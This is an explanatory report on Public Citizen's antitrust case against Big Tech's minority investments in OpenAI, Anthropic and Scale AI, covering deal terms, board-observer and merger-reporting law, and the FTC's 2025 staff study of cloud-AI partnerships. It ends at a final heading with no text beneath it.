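# Public Citizen's antitrust concerns over Big Tech investments in AI startups

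## What did Microsoft, Amazon and Google get for their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic?

Public Citizen is a US nonprofit consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. It writes to regulators, lobbies Congress, sues companies and government agencies, and publishes research on subjects from drug prices to campaign money. Robert Weissman, a lawyer, became its president in 2009 and is now co-president with Lisa Gilbert. Since 2023 the group has argued that Big Tech (the largest US technology companies, here mainly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) is gaining control of AI startups without buying them outright.

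Most of that argument concerns three partnerships. Microsoft backed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google each backed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law alongside the Justice Department, opened an inquiry into all three. Most of the contract terms were private then. Much more is public now, largely because Anthropic had to describe its backers when it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026.

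### Why the startups needed a cloud provider

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterward takes more chips. Data centers on that scale cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so young companies rent computing power from cloud providers. The largest providers are Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (through Azure) and Google.

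A startup's computing costs can exceed its revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, those costs were still 55 percent of a much larger revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic also has to order computing capacity well before it knows how much it will use. A cloud provider can supply both the money and the computing capacity that a startup in this position needs.

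The cloud provider has its own reasons to want a stake. A long contract with a fast-growing AI developer keeps the provider's data centers in use. The developer's models also attract other business customers to the provider's cloud, where the provider takes a cut of each sale. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and having a leading developer train on them helps promote the chips to other customers. If the developer's models beat the provider's own, the provider's shares in the developer offset some of the loss. Part of the investment also returns to the provider as revenue because the developer spends it on the provider's services, which critics call circular spending.

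### The terms in January 2024

Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, beginning with $1 billion in 2019. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft held a capped claim on the profits of the for-profit arm beneath it rather than ordinary shares. Press reports put that claim at 49 percent, while Microsoft said publicly that it owned no part of the company. Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider. In return for its investment, Microsoft could also build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and sell access to them through Azure. It had also just gained a nonvoting observer's seat on OpenAI's board.

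Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, of which it had paid $1.25 billion. It invested through convertible notes, loans that turn into shares when agreed conditions are met, and said they would leave it with a minority stake. Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. Amazon could offer Claude to its customers through Bedrock, the AWS service for renting AI models.

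Google committed about $2 billion to Anthropic, with $500 million upfront and up to $1.5 billion over time. It had bought a smaller stake earlier in 2023, when Anthropic called Google its "preferred" cloud provider. A few months later Anthropic called Amazon its "primary" provider, so neither term meant exclusive. Neither Amazon nor Google announced a profit share like Microsoft's.

### Microsoft and OpenAI since then

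The exclusive arrangement ended in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) confirmed that its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and the companies' revenue sharing would run until 2030. OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software calls the models, would also stay exclusive to Azure until then. But Microsoft let OpenAI look elsewhere for new computing capacity, keeping only a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply it.

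OpenAI restructured that October with Microsoft's support (OpenAI, 2025). Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Microsoft's claim on capped profits became an ordinary ownership share of about 27 percent, worth $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had committed by January 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032* lists the other terms. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft's rights to the models now ran to 2032. Those rights would stay exclusive, and the API would stay exclusive to Azure, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work. An independent panel would review any announcement by OpenAI that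 it had reached AGI.

That exclusivity lasted six months. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) published in April 2026, its license still runs to 2032, but OpenAI can now license other companies too. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total, and Microsoft pays OpenAI no revenue share. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress. Microsoft called itself "a major shareholder" but gave no new percentage. The 27 percent figure dates from October 2025, and later fundraising may have diluted the stake.

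OpenAI is still a large source of revenue for Microsoft, even under looser terms. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

OpenAI has meanwhile divided its computing orders among several suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a running count of signed computing contracts at face value, lists about $300 billion in OpenAI commitments to Oracle, more than the $250 billion OpenAI promised Microsoft in 2025. Amazon is now a large supplier to OpenAI as well. These totals are less firm than they appear, because OpenAI publishes no securities filing of its own and nobody has disclosed what it would cost to cancel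 most of its contracts.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic since then

Anthropic's filings are much more specific. Amazon had raised its investment from $4 billion to $18 billion by June 2026. It bought $8 billion in convertible notes through the end of 2025 and then $10 billion in nonvoting preferred stock, according to Amazon's accounts, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google had invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) and bought another $10 billion of shares alongside it.

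For years, outsiders could only guess how much of Anthropic these investments had bought. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still estimating Amazon's share, which it put in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms. The final prospectus settled the question. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price.

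None of those shares carries a vote. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as the shares the public bought but no say in general shareholder matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Because their shares don't vote, Amazon and Google are missing from the prospectus's sections on principal holders and related parties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic defines both groups by voting stock, which leaves out the largest relationships in the document.

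Amazon's 14.6 percent also understates its position, because it still holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if fully converted. They have not converted because Amazon's agreement stops conversion once its stake reaches 12 percent, a limit Amazon can waive but did not waive for the IPO. Press coverage does not explain how Amazon can own 14.6 percent under a 12 percent limit. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages use different share counts. Amazon's holding is a little under 11 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, which seems to include shares not yet issued.

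More money is available to Anthropic from Amazon and Google, with conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Google's remaining $10 billion depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found both the revenue targets and the capacity units blacked out in the published contracts.

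Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. It can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

| | January 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and OpenAI** | | |
| Stake | About $13 billion, for a capped share of profits | About 27 percent (October 2025) |
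| Cloud | Azure only | Any cloud, Azure first; $250 billion of extra Azure purchases |
| Models | License for Microsoft's products; resale through Azure | Nonexclusive license to 2032 |
| **Amazon and Anthropic** | | |
| Stake | Up to $4 billion in convertible notes | $18 billion invested; 14.6 percent, nonvoting, plus unconverted notes |
| Cloud | AWS "primary"; amount not public | AWS still primary; at least $110 billion to 2036 |
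| Models | Resale through Bedrock | Resale through Bedrock, for a fee |
| **Google and Anthropic** | | |
| Stake | About $2 billion committed | About $33 billion invested; 13.4 percent, nonvoting |
| Cloud | Google "preferred"; amount not public | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 |
| Models | Resale planned through Google's cloud | Resale through Google's cloud, for a fee |

### Which ties have tightened and which have loosened

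Exclusivity has loosened most, nearly all of it on OpenAI's side. In 2024 OpenAI could run its models only on one company's machines, but now it can buy computing from any company and sell through any of them. Anthropic started with two clouds and has added more. Its May 2026 funding announcement, also published by its investor GIC (2026), described Claude as the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, with AWS still the "primary cloud provider and training partner." Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, though either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's total contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion. The minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft are a little under a third of that.

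But Anthropic's additional suppliers have also taken stakes in it. Microsoft, the third cloud provider, agreed in late 2025 to invest in Anthropic, which must spend at least $44.9 billion with it by May 2033. Seven companies bought shares privately alongside the IPO, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Having several such investors instead of one gives Anthropic more room to bargain, though each still profits from its growth as both a supplier and a shareholder.

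The financial ties have tightened. Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which owes them at least $231 billion in cloud spending over the next decade. Even if Anthropic returned every invested dollar to them through this circular spending, it would still need some $180 billion from customers, lenders or other shareholders.

Anthropic also relies increasingly on the cloud providers to reach its customers. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up 11 percent of its revenue in 2023 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The providers keep a fee on those sales, and Anthropic told investors that the providers can also see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google and Amazon depend much less on Anthropic than it does on them. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's minimum spending equals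 about 4 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, and 1.5 percent of Amazon's. Microsoft depends more on OpenAI than either company does on Anthropic.

Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It lists the risk that they could put their own computing needs, or those of rival startups they have backed, ahead of Anthropic's. Prospectuses list possible risks broadly, so this is weak evidence that they have done so. Zinner similarly points out that although the financing contracts give the suppliers rights that their nonvoting shares do not, this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

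## What is Public Citizen's antitrust argument, and does it hold in law?

On December 20, 2023, Public Citizen and 22 other advocacy groups wrote to the heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division, asking them to investigate Big Tech's growing hold on AI. By the groups' count, since 2010 Google had bought 21 AI startups, Meta 18, Microsoft 17 and Amazon 10, while Apple had bought 21 since 2017. The tally doesn't include prices or market shares, so it provides very little evidence of how the purchases affected competition.

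The groups' other, more original suggestion was that the companies, facing tougher merger enforcement, might be taking large minority stakes in AI developers to avoid the scrutiny that a purchase would bring. By August 2025, Public Citizen was making this claim more firmly. In *FTC Should Investigate Meta-Scale AI Deal*, a letter to the FTC, the group and 11 allies called the structure of one such investment "a deliberate attempt to evade FTC scrutiny."

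In the December letter, the groups named only Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Many of them had also written to the agencies on November 17, though the groups did not list which of them had done so. The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten allied groups mentioned Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic in a separate letter to the White House on December 4, which Public Citizen did not sign.

In the letters it did sign, the argument has three steps:

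1. A large stake gives the investor influence over the startup, even without a majority of the votes.
2. Because the investor has not bought the startup, the deal escapes merger review.
3. The investor can then use its influence to weaken rivals, or to absorb a company that might have displaced it.

### Did Microsoft gain influence over OpenAI?

The groups' main evidence of influence was a crisis at OpenAI the month before. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and everyone else at OpenAI, employees threatened a mass resignation, and Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Microsoft then gained a nonvoting observer seat, which let it attend board meetings and see the papers. The groups argued that the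 seat would let Microsoft learn OpenAI's plans and steer its decisions out of public view.

Public Citizen, acting alone, also cited these events in an argument under nonprofit law. On January 9, 2024, Weissman's *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* asked the state to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit had lost control of its for-profit company. OpenAI had registered as a charity whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and the nonprofit was formally in charge. Weissman argued that the two sides had fought the previous November and the for-profit side had won. If so, he said, the nonprofit was no longer serving its purpose, and the state should seek to dissolve it and transfer its assets to another charity.

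This argument needed less proof than an antitrust case, because charity law requires a nonprofit to pursue its stated purpose, whether or not competition is harmed. But Weissman admitted that OpenAI's structure was unclear. He also noted that employees had a personal reason to want Altman back, since his dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Public Citizen returned to the subject in later letters about OpenAI's nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring, which California and Delaware approved, left the nonprofit with 26 percent of the for-profit company. The nonprofit's board still controls the company, according to testimony that California Insider reported.

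Better evidence of Microsoft's influence came out in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. One exhibit was a text thread from November 2023 in which Microsoft executives discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board with Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged opposing Greene because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI and no seat on its board, yet its executives were vetting the people who would oversee OpenAI. The messages do not show whether the executives' objections kept anyone off the board.

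Some of Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Courthouse News reported that he had no prior knowledge of Altman's dismissal, and a company in control of OpenAI would presumably have known. He also described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI." Microsoft's power that week seems to have come mostly from its license to OpenAI's models and its ability to hire the people who built them. It might have had both with a much smaller stake, which would weaken an argument based on ownership.

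In January 2026, the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The trial did not settle that question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

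Much less is publicly known about investors' influence at Anthropic. Google's 2023 purchase of nonvoting shares came with consultation rights on major business issues, according to Verdict's *US DoJ seeks to unwind Google-Anthropic partnership*. Such rights can give an investor influence even without a vote.

### Does the law treat a board observer as a director?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law from 1914, forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The ban applies without proof that the overlap did any harm. But the text does not mention observers, so the coalition relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition." In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC had read section 5 to cover some overlaps that section 8 misses. Two of its commissioners had argued in 2020 that observers are among those overlaps. They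 wrote that observers don't have a vote, but "they certainly have a say." The law firm Cadwalader quotes the passage at length in its memo *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* (2025).

The FTC ordinarily has no authority over nonprofits, so the groups also had to explain why it had authority over OpenAI's. They argued that the nonprofit ran an $86 billion business and worked for the benefit of investors such as Microsoft.

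In January 2025 both agencies gave the coalition some support in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) argued that an observer may count as a director under section 8 "in certain circumstances," and that a company could not, for example, send an observer into a competitor's meetings to get around the ban. The agencies took no position on what Microsoft had done or on whether its relationship with OpenAI amounted to "an unregulated merger."

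All the FTC's commissioners backed the filing, but two doubted the part closest to the coalition's argument. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, wrote that the section 5 argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law." Ferguson became the FTC's chair that month, so the coalition had chosen a theory that the next chair doubted. The section 8 theory had support from both parties.

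No court has decided the question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Musk's section 8 claim in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She found no continuing injury to stop, because Microsoft's observer, Deannah Templeton, had left four months before Musk added the claim. The order also describes a more conventional overlap that the coalition never mentioned. Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board since 2017, was a full director on OpenAI's board until March 2023.

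Even if a judge accepted that section 8 covers observers, the court would still have to consider the section's exemptions. One applies when either company's competing sales are less than 2 percent of its total sales. Microsoft's revenue was about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, so it could have had about $4 billion in sales that competed with OpenAI and remained exempt. The usual remedy for a violation is to end the overlap, which Microsoft did when it gave up its observer seat in July 2024.

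### Do minority stakes escape merger review?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, covers buying any part of another company's stock, not only a whole company, where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition." Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this point about Microsoft and OpenAI to Nover in *Governments sniff around Microsoft’s OpenAI deal*. The section exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition.

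Public Citizen's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 1957 ruling against du Pont. The chemical company bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and it sold General Motors paint and fabrics. The Court held that the stake violated section 7 because du Pont's strong position as a supplier came partly from its shares rather than entirely from its products. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer and sells it computing power is in a similar position. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, unlike du Pont's shares in General Motors.

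Guideline 11 of the agencies' December 2023 merger guidelines covers such stakes. Under it, the agencies examine whether a minority investor can influence a company's decisions or see its sensitive information, and whether the stake gives the investor less reason to compete. In the Scale AI letter, Public Citizen and its allies wrote that the guidelines "clearly cover this transaction." The agencies can examine the deal under the guidelines, but they do not bind courts, and the agencies would still have to prove likely harm. The FTC said in February 2025 that it would keep using the guidelines, according to The Hill's *Democrats demand information from Microsoft, Google on AI deals*.

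What a minority stake can escape is the duty to report. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify both agencies before closing certain large deals and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to look further. The groups wrote that Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI fell "just below the 50% threshold for mandatory reporting." The actual rules depend on what the investor buys:

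| What the investor buys | When it must report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Generally when the holding is worth more than a set amount ($126.4 million for the smallest reportable deals in 2025), whatever the percentage | An ordinary share purchase |
| Nonvoting shares | No report at any percentage | Meta in Scale AI; Google in Anthropic |
| Notes that convert into voting shares | Not until conversion | A loan to a startup that the lender can swap for voting stock |
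| An interest in a limited liability company (LLC) | Only when it brings a right to at least half the profits, or half the assets if the company dissolves | Microsoft in OpenAI before the 2025 restructuring |

For voting shares, 50 percent matters only as one of several thresholds at which an investor that has already reported must report again. Meta's shares in Scale AI were nonvoting, so under these rules Meta would have had nothing to report whether it held 49 percent or 60 percent. The groups were right that the deal's structure kept it out of the reporting system, but they attributed this to the size of the stake rather than to the shares being nonvoting.

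The 50 percent rule fits Microsoft and OpenAI much better. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then an LLC, and Microsoft's reported interest was 49 percent. The companies had not published the profit-sharing formula, so outsiders could not check whether Microsoft's share reached 50 percent.

Not having to report a deal helps the companies because the agencies don't get to review it in advance, and if they object later, they must ask a court to undo a completed deal. It is harder to show that a company chose its structure for this reason. Some support comes from Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, who is on the other side of the debate. He told GZERO Media (2024) that fear of the FTC "makes investments relatively more attractive than acquisitions." He meant this as a criticism of the FTC, but it is close to what the coalition had suspected a month earlier.

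### Could Meta use Scale AI against its rivals?

The Scale AI letter is the fullest version of the argument. Scale AI labels and sorts the data that companies use to train AI models, and its customers included most of Meta's main rivals in AI. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company. In Public Citizen's press release, *FTC Should Investigate Meta’s Acquisition of Scale AI*, its Big Tech accountability advocate, J.B. Branch, put the price at $14.8 billion. The $14.3 billion figure, which Axios (2025) also used, fits better with the letter's valuation of about $29 billion.

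Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its new superintelligence lab but kept a seat on Scale's board. The groups argued that this gave Meta a say in running Scale and a way to learn what Scale's customers were doing. They called the deal a "de facto vertical merger," meaning Meta had in effect taken over a supplier. In the press release, however, Branch called Scale "a competitor." Section 8 applies only to competitors, so it does little about Wang's two roles if Scale is mainly a supplier.

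The groups most feared foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from something they need or making it more expensive. They argued that Meta could now do this with Scale's data services and had good reason to. Their strongest evidence was that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's xAI had all reportedly ended their contracts with Scale after the deal because they worried it could expose their research plans to Meta.

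These departures show that the worry about confidential information was serious, since customers do not usually drop a major supplier over a remote risk. They are much weaker evidence of foreclosure, because Meta did not cut anyone off and four of the largest AI developers could apparently manage without Scale within two months of the announcement. If they had good alternatives, Meta had bought a supplier its rivals did not need. The groups have a case if the alternatives were worse or more expensive, but they gave no prices, market shares or account of where the customers went, all of which an FTC lawyer would need to win under section 7.

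The groups also relied on the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, which they described as a challenge to Meta's "buy or bury" strategy. The lawsuit now gives their argument less support. A federal court found that Meta had not illegally monopolized social networking, and the FTC is appealing, according to MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC* (2026).

### Would the same harm arise at OpenAI and Anthropic?

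An investor in an AI developer could also do harm by competing less hard against it. Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, told Nover that Microsoft's partial ownership of OpenAI could "soften" competition between the two companies. If Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, every dollar of profit that its Copilot assistant takes from ChatGPT costs Microsoft 27 cents through its stake. Microsoft still gains by winning customers from OpenAI, but less than it would by winning them from a company in which it has no stake.

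The same arithmetic makes sabotage less likely, because an investor that harms a company it partly owns also harms itself. It has more incentive to harm the company's rivals. A cloud provider could, for example, give other AI developers worse prices or less computing capacity. Section 7 would cover a stake that made this likely, but none of the letters gives an example of a provider doing it.

Reporting rules also weaken the fear that Big Tech will absorb these startups. To take over OpenAI or Anthropic outright, an investor would have to buy a controlling stake and report a purchase of that size to the antitrust agencies. A minority stake might make a takeover easier to arrange, but the investor would still have to report the takeover. The agencies would have less warning if the investor instead hired the startup's leaders and licensed its technology.

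### What do the companies and economists reply?

When the FTC opened its inquiry in January 2024, Rima Alaily, Microsoft's vice president for competition matters, said that "partnerships between independent companies" promote competition and speed up innovation, Rappler reported. Her statement assumes that OpenAI was independent, but the coalition's whole argument is that it no longer was. Google said it hoped the inquiry would expose companies with a "long history of locking-in customers," which reads more like a complaint about its competitors than a defense of these deals.

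Courts have so far been cautious about what they infer from an investment. In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Microsoft's major investment in OpenAI did not by itself show that the two had agreed to collude. Section 7 does not require such an agreement, so the ruling does not affect the coalition's main theory.

The economic reply is stronger. Without Big Tech's money, a startup may never be able to afford the computing it needs to compete. Nadella testified that Microsoft backed OpenAI after other potential investors had passed (Quartz, 2026). Corporate investors supplied 90 percent of private funding for generative AI in 2023, up from about 40 percent in earlier years, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Rappler. Public Citizen could cite the same figure as evidence that startups depend on Big Tech, but it also suggests that blocking these deals in 2023 would have left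 OpenAI and Anthropic with far less money to compete.

But this reply justifies the investment more than the conditions attached to it. A regulator could ban observer seats or exclusive cloud contracts and still allow the investment. Microsoft remained a major shareholder in OpenAI after giving up both. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have invested on those terms in 2019. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. An investor taking that risk would probably have wanted near-exclusivity in return.

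## What did the FTC inquiry find, and what did regulators do next?

On January 25, 2024, five weeks after Public Citizen and its allies asked for an investigation, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders and gave the companies 45 days to respond.

The orders relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written answers and documents from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. The FTC can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. It must bring a case to fine a company, block a deal or rewrite a contract, though a 6(b) study can help it decide whether to bring one.

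The FTC asked for the contracts, the reasons behind them, and the companies' own analyses of how the deals would affect competition. It also asked how much each cloud provider influenced its partner's decisions on products, prices and hiring. The companies kept sending material until September 2024. The FTC sent no orders to rival cloud providers, rival AI developers or customers, so it heard only from companies that had signed the deals.

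Public Citizen does not appear to have issued a statement when the inquiry opened. The evidence of its support is the letter it had signed in December and its later use of the FTC's findings. Other groups publicly welcomed the news. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, said the institute was "thrilled," and Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project called the deals "quasi-mergers." Public Knowledge, a separate organization from Public Citizen, also applauded the inquiry.

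Nothing public shows that the December letter prompted the orders. The UK's competition regulator had begun looking at Microsoft and OpenAI 12 days before the groups sent the letter. The FTC's study was also broader than the letter, which named only Microsoft's deal.

### What did the FTC's staff find?

On January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, the FTC published its findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff in the agency's technology office wrote the report and cautioned that it was not a formal legal or economic analysis and that they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. To protect confidential information, they removed most company names from the internal documents they quoted, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership and readers often cannot tell which.

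All the cloud providers had gained a financial interest in their partners, through equity or a claim on profits, and internal documents confirmed that several also shared revenue. Some documents discussed the possibility that a cloud provider would one day buy its partner outright, though some companies were less receptive. This slightly supports the coalition's fear that Big Tech will absorb these startups, but discussing a possible acquisition doesn't mean a company is planning one.

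Staff found that at least one agreement let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff considered these rights a possible way to influence developers but noted that providers had used them to different degrees. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

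OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud was already public, but the parity terms were less familiar. These terms require a developer to treat its investor's cloud as well as its own sales channels. Under at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the investor's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially better model. A startup bound by such a term has fewer ways to win customers away from its investor's platform, and the investor can enforce the term without votes or a board seat.

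The most detailed evidence concerned sensitive information. One cloud provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the partners to share financial and performance data. Some employees worked inside the partner company, an arrangement one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

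All three cloud providers also sell their own AI models, so they were learning about a competitor as well as a customer. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue its work. That is strong evidence for Public Citizen's claim that an investor can get much of the benefit of buying a company without buying it.

In return, the startups received benefits including engineering help, access to business customers and a say in the design of new chips. Some also received discounts much larger than the cloud providers advertised. FTC staff did not know whether other large customers had privately negotiated discounts as large, so the discounts are not evidence that the providers favored their partners.

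### How does circular spending work?

Staff also confirmed the circular spending, finding that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a startup, which must spend $800 million of it on the provider's services. If the provider spends $500 million supplying those services, it pays out $1.5 billion and gets $800 million back, so its $1 billion of shares cost a net $700 million. It can also report $800 million in revenue, all of which came from its own investment. The startup has $200 million left to spend elsewhere.

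The provider saves the $300 million only if its machines would otherwise have been idle. If another customer would have paid $800 million for the same capacity, the provider gives up $300 million in profit on that sale, and the shares cost it the full $1 billion. Computing power was scarce when the FTC was collecting documents. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity." So the provider's main benefit was probably a large customer committed for years, rather than cheaper shares.

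The internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. One provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that its risk was limited because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the startup ran out of money.

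None of this is illegal in itself, and a startup that trains large models would spend heavily on computing anyway. Competition suffers if the commitment keeps other cloud providers from winning a customer they need to grow, or keeps the startup from moving to a better supplier. The FTC would have needed evidence from those other providers to show either effect.

### What risks did staff say to watch?

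Staff put their concerns about competition in a separate chapter, section 5, on "areas to watch." They wrote that the partnerships "could" or "might" have three effects:

| Possible effect | Evidence staff gave | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers get less computing power or talent | One cloud provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups | Whether providers held back capacity to help their partners |
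| Startups find it harder to change cloud providers | Spending commitments, exclusivity terms, and software that works only with one provider's chips | Whether a startup had wanted to leave and could not |
| Cloud providers use a partner's information to compete with it | Shared models, training methods, finances and customer data | Whether any partner lost business as a result |

The evidence on switching cloud providers included OpenAI's move to Microsoft's Azure, which it agreed to in July 2019. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. But that move was onto an investor's cloud, and OpenAI has since spread its computing across several suppliers. Switching is therefore slow, but a startup with enough money can do it.

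The partnerships' effect on the shortage of computing power is harder to judge. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, which encouraged hoarding. If its AI partner was among them, the partnership may have made the shortage worse for everyone else. But demand for chips exceeded supply across the industry, so startups would probably have faced long waits even without these investments.

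### Was this chapter speculation?

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to the chapter on risks. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) wrote that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He noted that staff had described the effect on competition as "beyond the scope" of their work. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism."

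Ferguson was right that the study could prove little. Staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition would require information from other companies in the market, which they had not collected. They added that any harm would depend on whether rivals had good substitutes. FTC chair Lina Khan was less careful in the agency's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need.

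But the chapter contains more than "speculation." It quotes companies' internal documents, including the complaint about hoarding, the admission about unserved startups, and a respondent's warning that cloud providers might be "cloning" their partners' research. A reader who followed Ferguson's advice would miss these. It is also normal for a market study to list open questions, since the agency has to decide what to investigate next.

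Ferguson wrote that the FTC must make sure Big Tech companies do not control AI innovators to protect themselves from competition. This view is very close to Public Citizen's position.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by Ferguson, Holyoak (2025) valued the report for describing the partnerships in more detail than was previously public. She suggested that future work might examine whether contracts between these companies could restrict free speech, for example through product design requirements. She did not identify any such term in the three partnerships.

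### How did the UK reviews end?

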